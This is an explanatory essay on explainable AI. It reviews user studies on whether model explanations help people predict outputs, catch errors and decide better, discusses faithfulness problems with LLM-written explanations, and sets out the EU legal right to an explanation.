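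We trust people's reports about themselves more on some subjects than on others, so accepting such fallible reports from loan officers does not commit us to accepting them from language models. If someone says that coriander tastes of soap to her, others believe her, because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. If she adds that this is why she left the restaurant early, she may be wrong about the cause. Language models have no comparable record of reliability about their internal states, and they learned to talk about such states largely from text by people, whose internal states are different. We therefore have reason to trust models' reports less at first, but we could trust a model's reports on a subject more if they repeatedly passed independent tests.

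A claim about what caused a decision needs the same kind of evidence whether it comes from a person or a language model. If a loan officer said sincerely that he never considered addresses, the regulator would still compare his decisions across districts. If she showed him the same application again with a different address, he might remember the first version. She can give a language model each version with no record of the other, so she has less reason to rely on its explanation.

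## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can be entirely true of the loan network and still be no use to the loan officer who reads it. To find out whether explanations are useful, researchers give them to some people, withhold them from others and compare what the two groups can do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that nobody can measure intelligibility directly, only its effects on people's behaviour. Researchers mostly look at four things, which in the loan case would be:

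- whether the officer can predict the score that the network will give the next applicant;
- whether he notices when a score is wrong;
- whether he and the network together make better decisions than either would alone;
- whether he feels that he understands the network.

The feeling of understanding is the easiest of the four to measure, because a questionnaire is enough. Experiments show that the four often don't rise and fall together, so this feeling isn't a fair substitute for the other three.

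### Readable models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. Some people had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, while the rest saw only its predictions. The models gave the same predictions for almost all the flats, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

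The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see inside the two-variable model guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-variable model as a black box, even though on average they would have done better to accept the model's price.

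The last flats had odd layouts. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it by adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see that the model added $350,000 per bathroom had the information to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box did.

The result was the same in a second experiment, in which the researchers divided all the prices by ten to bring them nearer to those in the rest of the country. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they heard about the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

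weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The simple, visible model again had no more influence than the complicated, hidden one. This time, people who could see inside the model were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth experiment, they were worse again, unless an on-screen message warned them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself.

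These experiments complicate Rudin's case for readable models but don't refute it. The participants were laypeople pricing one flat after another with a formula on the screen. The researchers were looking for a weakness, found one by reading the same formula, and designed the odd flats to exploit it. A readable model may therefore help an auditor even if it does nothing for a busy loan officer. The experiments also suggest two easy precautions: the bank could ask the officer for his own assessment before showing him the score, and it could flag unusual applications.

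### Predicting what a network will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether post hoc explanations help people predict the outputs of neural networks. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

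In one test, students studied 16 examples of the network's answers and predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same examples again, now with explanations, and predicted the new cases again. In the other test, they saw a case with the network's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The network was wrong about half of the cases, so students could not do well just by working out the right answer.

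The students used LIME or one of four alternatives. Anchor gives a condition under which the network will very probably repeat its answer. The prototype method uses a network that compares each case with typical ones, and shows the student the closest. The decision boundary method lists changes that would reverse the answer, and a composite combines all four. These are the results for the income network:

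| Method | Change in students' accuracy (percentage points) | Average rating of the explanations (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Composite | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Only the gain from LIME was statistically significant. On film reviews, no method had a clear effect. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 points but did not help with new ones. That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. The study was also small, so it could easily have missed a gain of five points from one of the other methods.

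In one failure, the network had rated a review positive, and Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so the students couldn't tell from it that the network would now call the review negative.

The ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Students gave the composite the second-highest rating for the income network, although it helped them least. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict the network's next answer correctly.

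### Deciding with the help of an AI

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was more accurate alone than the people it helped. In one study, people judging whether reviews were deceptive were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people could have improved just by deferring to it more often.

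Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI performed about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. The researchers paid bonuses large enough to motivate people to try to beat the AI.

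On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the recommendation. No kind of explanation improved significantly on showing the confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If an explanation made people two percentage points more accurate on those 42, each person would gain 0.84 correct answers on average, and a drop of 10.5 points on the other eight would cancel that gain. For book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation seemed to help people when the AI was wrong. Most people could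 recognise those mistakes without help, which may have made them more cautious.

Some participants saw passages that a person had picked out, or arguments that a person had written for the law questions, and they did no better, so poor explanations were not the whole problem. The arguments defended the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and a good argument for a wrong answer can persuade people. Still, on beer reviews, 70% of those who saw one kind of human-made explanation called the AI's help useful, against 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

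### What later evidence adds

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares explained advice with an alternative in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and someone else decides when they disagree. The comparison covers 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people in 16 experimental conditions with explained advice. Separate judgements were more accurate in 11 conditions, less accurate in three and about the same in two. When dermatologists made the decisions, explained advice was no better than plain advice, while separate judgements raised accuracy by three percentage points. Some of the data come from Bansal and colleagues, so the comparison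 partly reuses the same evidence. The results do fit the third experiment with flats, in which people also formed an opinion before they saw the model's.

Explanations do help in some tasks, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that this depends on how much information they add to what people already have. It reanalyses two earlier studies. In the study of deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions, but in the study of positive and negative reviews, the explanations contained little that people did not already know. This makes sense, since anyone who can read a review can see that "delicious" is praise, but few people know which words are typical of a fake. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they lack, then choosing explanations that supply it.

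The same reasoning may explain some of the contradictions between studies. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews several. In a study of income prediction, explanations that listed important variables tended to make people rely too much on a mistaken AI. In a study of stock trading, explanations that gave similar examples were the more misleading kind when the AI was confident. A style of explanation that is safe for one task may therefore be unsafe for another.

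Language models' explanations are more fluent than a list of variables, which could make them more helpful or more misleading. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), they produced better results on verbal logical reasoning than the other kinds of help tested, but the best kind varied between tasks. According to the paper, a fluent but incorrect rationale can also hide an error.

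*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) is less encouraging. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 (30%) were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation by a language model. It was lower among those who read an explanation designed to be extremely persuasive, and about as low among those who read a version designed to be less persuasive. In groups of about 80, chance can move the share by ten percentage points either way, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. But their other results also gave them no reason to think that persuasive explanations improve decisions.

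Unlike the evidence available in 2020, newer evidence shows that explanations can help people who lack the relevant information. Language models may be good at supplying that information for some tasks, but there is still little sign that explanations in general help people tell when an AI is wrong.

### The feeling of understanding

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues reported an experiment in which someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, almost as many as for a real reason. With 20 pages, the empty reason had no effect. People apparently paid more attention to the reason when agreeing meant a longer wait.

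A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations in an app that recommended meals, and found that people trusted the app about as much as when it gave real explanations. The study had only 30 participants, and little depends on a meal recommendation. People who are refused a loan have more at stake, so they might read the reasons more critically.

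*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also included empty explanations. Participants used explanations to judge which of two models was more accurate, but some of the explanations were just randomly chosen variables with random weights. Since these contained no information, people should have picked each model about half the time, but their choices were further from an even split than the researchers expected.

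Even a real explanation can leave people with a false sense of understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain.

Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in explainable AI in 2021. They gave SHAP values for individual predictions to people without technical training, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online, and let them work out how the model behaved in general. Participants became less confident that they understood the model after answering questions about it. This mistake is easy to make with SHAP values because a column of them looks like a set of rules, even though each value applies to a single case. A bank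 that surveys its loan officers should therefore ask them to predict a few scores before asking how well they understand the network.

### Tailored explanations and dialogue

Miller and the explanatory pragmatists hold that a good explanation depends on who is asking and why. If they are right, a single explanation for everyone will disappoint most people. Several research groups propose using language models to write a version for each audience.

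*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes building explanations in layers. A technical method first explains the model's prediction, experts then add their knowledge of the subject, and a language model puts the result into everyday words. The paper supports the proposal with illustrative case studies. The text that an applicant reads would at least start from an analysis of the model, although each rewriting could lose or add something.

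When an AI recommends changing a patient's dose, a nurse may see that age contributed +0.12 and kidney function +0.15, but she would rather know why the change makes medical sense. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) want systems to answer her question and, "where appropriate", to put an account that is plausible in context ahead of full detail about the algorithm. They base their design principles on work with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts, and illustrate them with screen mock-ups.

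The nurse's question is a good one, but it isn't about the AI. "Patients with weak kidneys need less of this drug" can be true even if the system ignored the patient's kidneys and relied on their postcode. If a system always makes its recommendations sound medically sensible, the wrong ones will sound sensible too. Meske and colleagues recognise that such explanations must remain faithful, and treat this as a governance question.

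*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* tested explanations tailored to how people recognise fake reviews. The researchers interviewed ten people, who distrusted long, polished reviews, for example, and trusted those that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for a language model, and 166 people then compared the model's written explanations with highlighted words on six reviews each. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (the written explanation much better), the written explanations scored 1.31 for understandability, 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.22 for trust.

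These preferences are large, but it is hard to tell what people were responding to. Ratings for understandability and satisfaction correlated at about 0.99, so the questionnaire could not separate understanding an explanation from liking it. Nobody measured whether people became better at detecting fakes or at predicting the classifier.

The two kinds of explanation were about different things. The highlighted words came from an analysis of a trained classifier. Under the published instructions, the language model receives the text of the review, labels the review fake or genuine itself, and justifies that label with the cues from the interviews. A second instruction is to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers. The instructions don't refer to how the classifier reached its verdict, so the explanation could be the same whatever the classifier had done.

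Another drawback of building explanations from people's own cues is that the cues may be wrong. One interviewee trusted a plainly written review, thinking nobody would pay for such a text, but it was fake. In two studies that Bansal and colleagues cite, unaided people recognised deceptive reviews only 51% and 55% of the time, little better than chance. An explanation that matches people's mistaken beliefs will seem clear to them and may strengthen those beliefs.

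The researchers acknowledge the tension between fidelity and intelligibility, and propose judging explanations on both. One way to check fidelity would be to adapt the test that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps, by replacing the classifier with an untrained one and seeing whether the explanations change. Explanations that stay the same are not explanations of the classifier.

Dialogue might solve part of the problem, because a person who can ask questions doesn't have to rely on someone else's guess about what she wants to know. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, report a review by Hoffman of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021. In that review, interactive systems that adapt to their users contributed most to understanding but were used least. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that experts should test and certify what AI systems do, and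 that post hoc explanations are the wrong way to win users' trust.

In 2023, Dylan Slack and colleagues introduced TalkToModel, which lets people ask about a model's predictions in ordinary language. Of the health workers who tried it on a disease-prediction system, 73% said they would choose it over a point-and-click alternative. These preferences are encouraging for a product, but the experiments with ratings show why they can't establish that people decide better. The risk that explanations drift from the model also depends on the design. If the program answers "Would Anna still get the loan without her job?" by running the loan model on the altered application, the answer is as reliable as the model's output. If a language model composes a plausible reply without running the loan model, the reply may be wrong, and Anna may trust it more because it answers her own question.

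### What the law requires

In the European Union, some people have a legal right to an explanation, and courts have begun to decide what counts as one. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The customer asked the agency how it had reached that result. An Austrian court found that the agency had not provided the meaningful information about the logic involved that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the decision, so the customer went to a second court, which asked the EU Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

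On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that, for a credit score, it might be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

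The Court thus requires both fidelity and intelligibility. A bank would not meet this standard by sending an applicant all 12,100 weights of its network, which she could not understand, or by blaming her income when her address had made the difference. The Court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, which the bank can verify by running the network again. But, as in Ben's case, such an explanation can leave out a requirement that the person already meets. The Court's wording also allows a better answer, in which the bank could report the effects of several changes.

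The agency had argued that it needed to protect its trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A regulator may therefore see details that the applicant never receives.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. But if a loan officer seriously weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant may have no claim under this rule.

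Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask whoever uses certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision need not be fully automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR obliges a bank to test its explanations on applicants, so a bank could formally comply by giving applicants an explanation they like but cannot use.

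A recent amendment has made it less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86. The AI Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the amendment, in force since 27 July, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, and a bank could argue that these do not yet apply. Until a court settles the point, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated can more safely rely on the GDPR.
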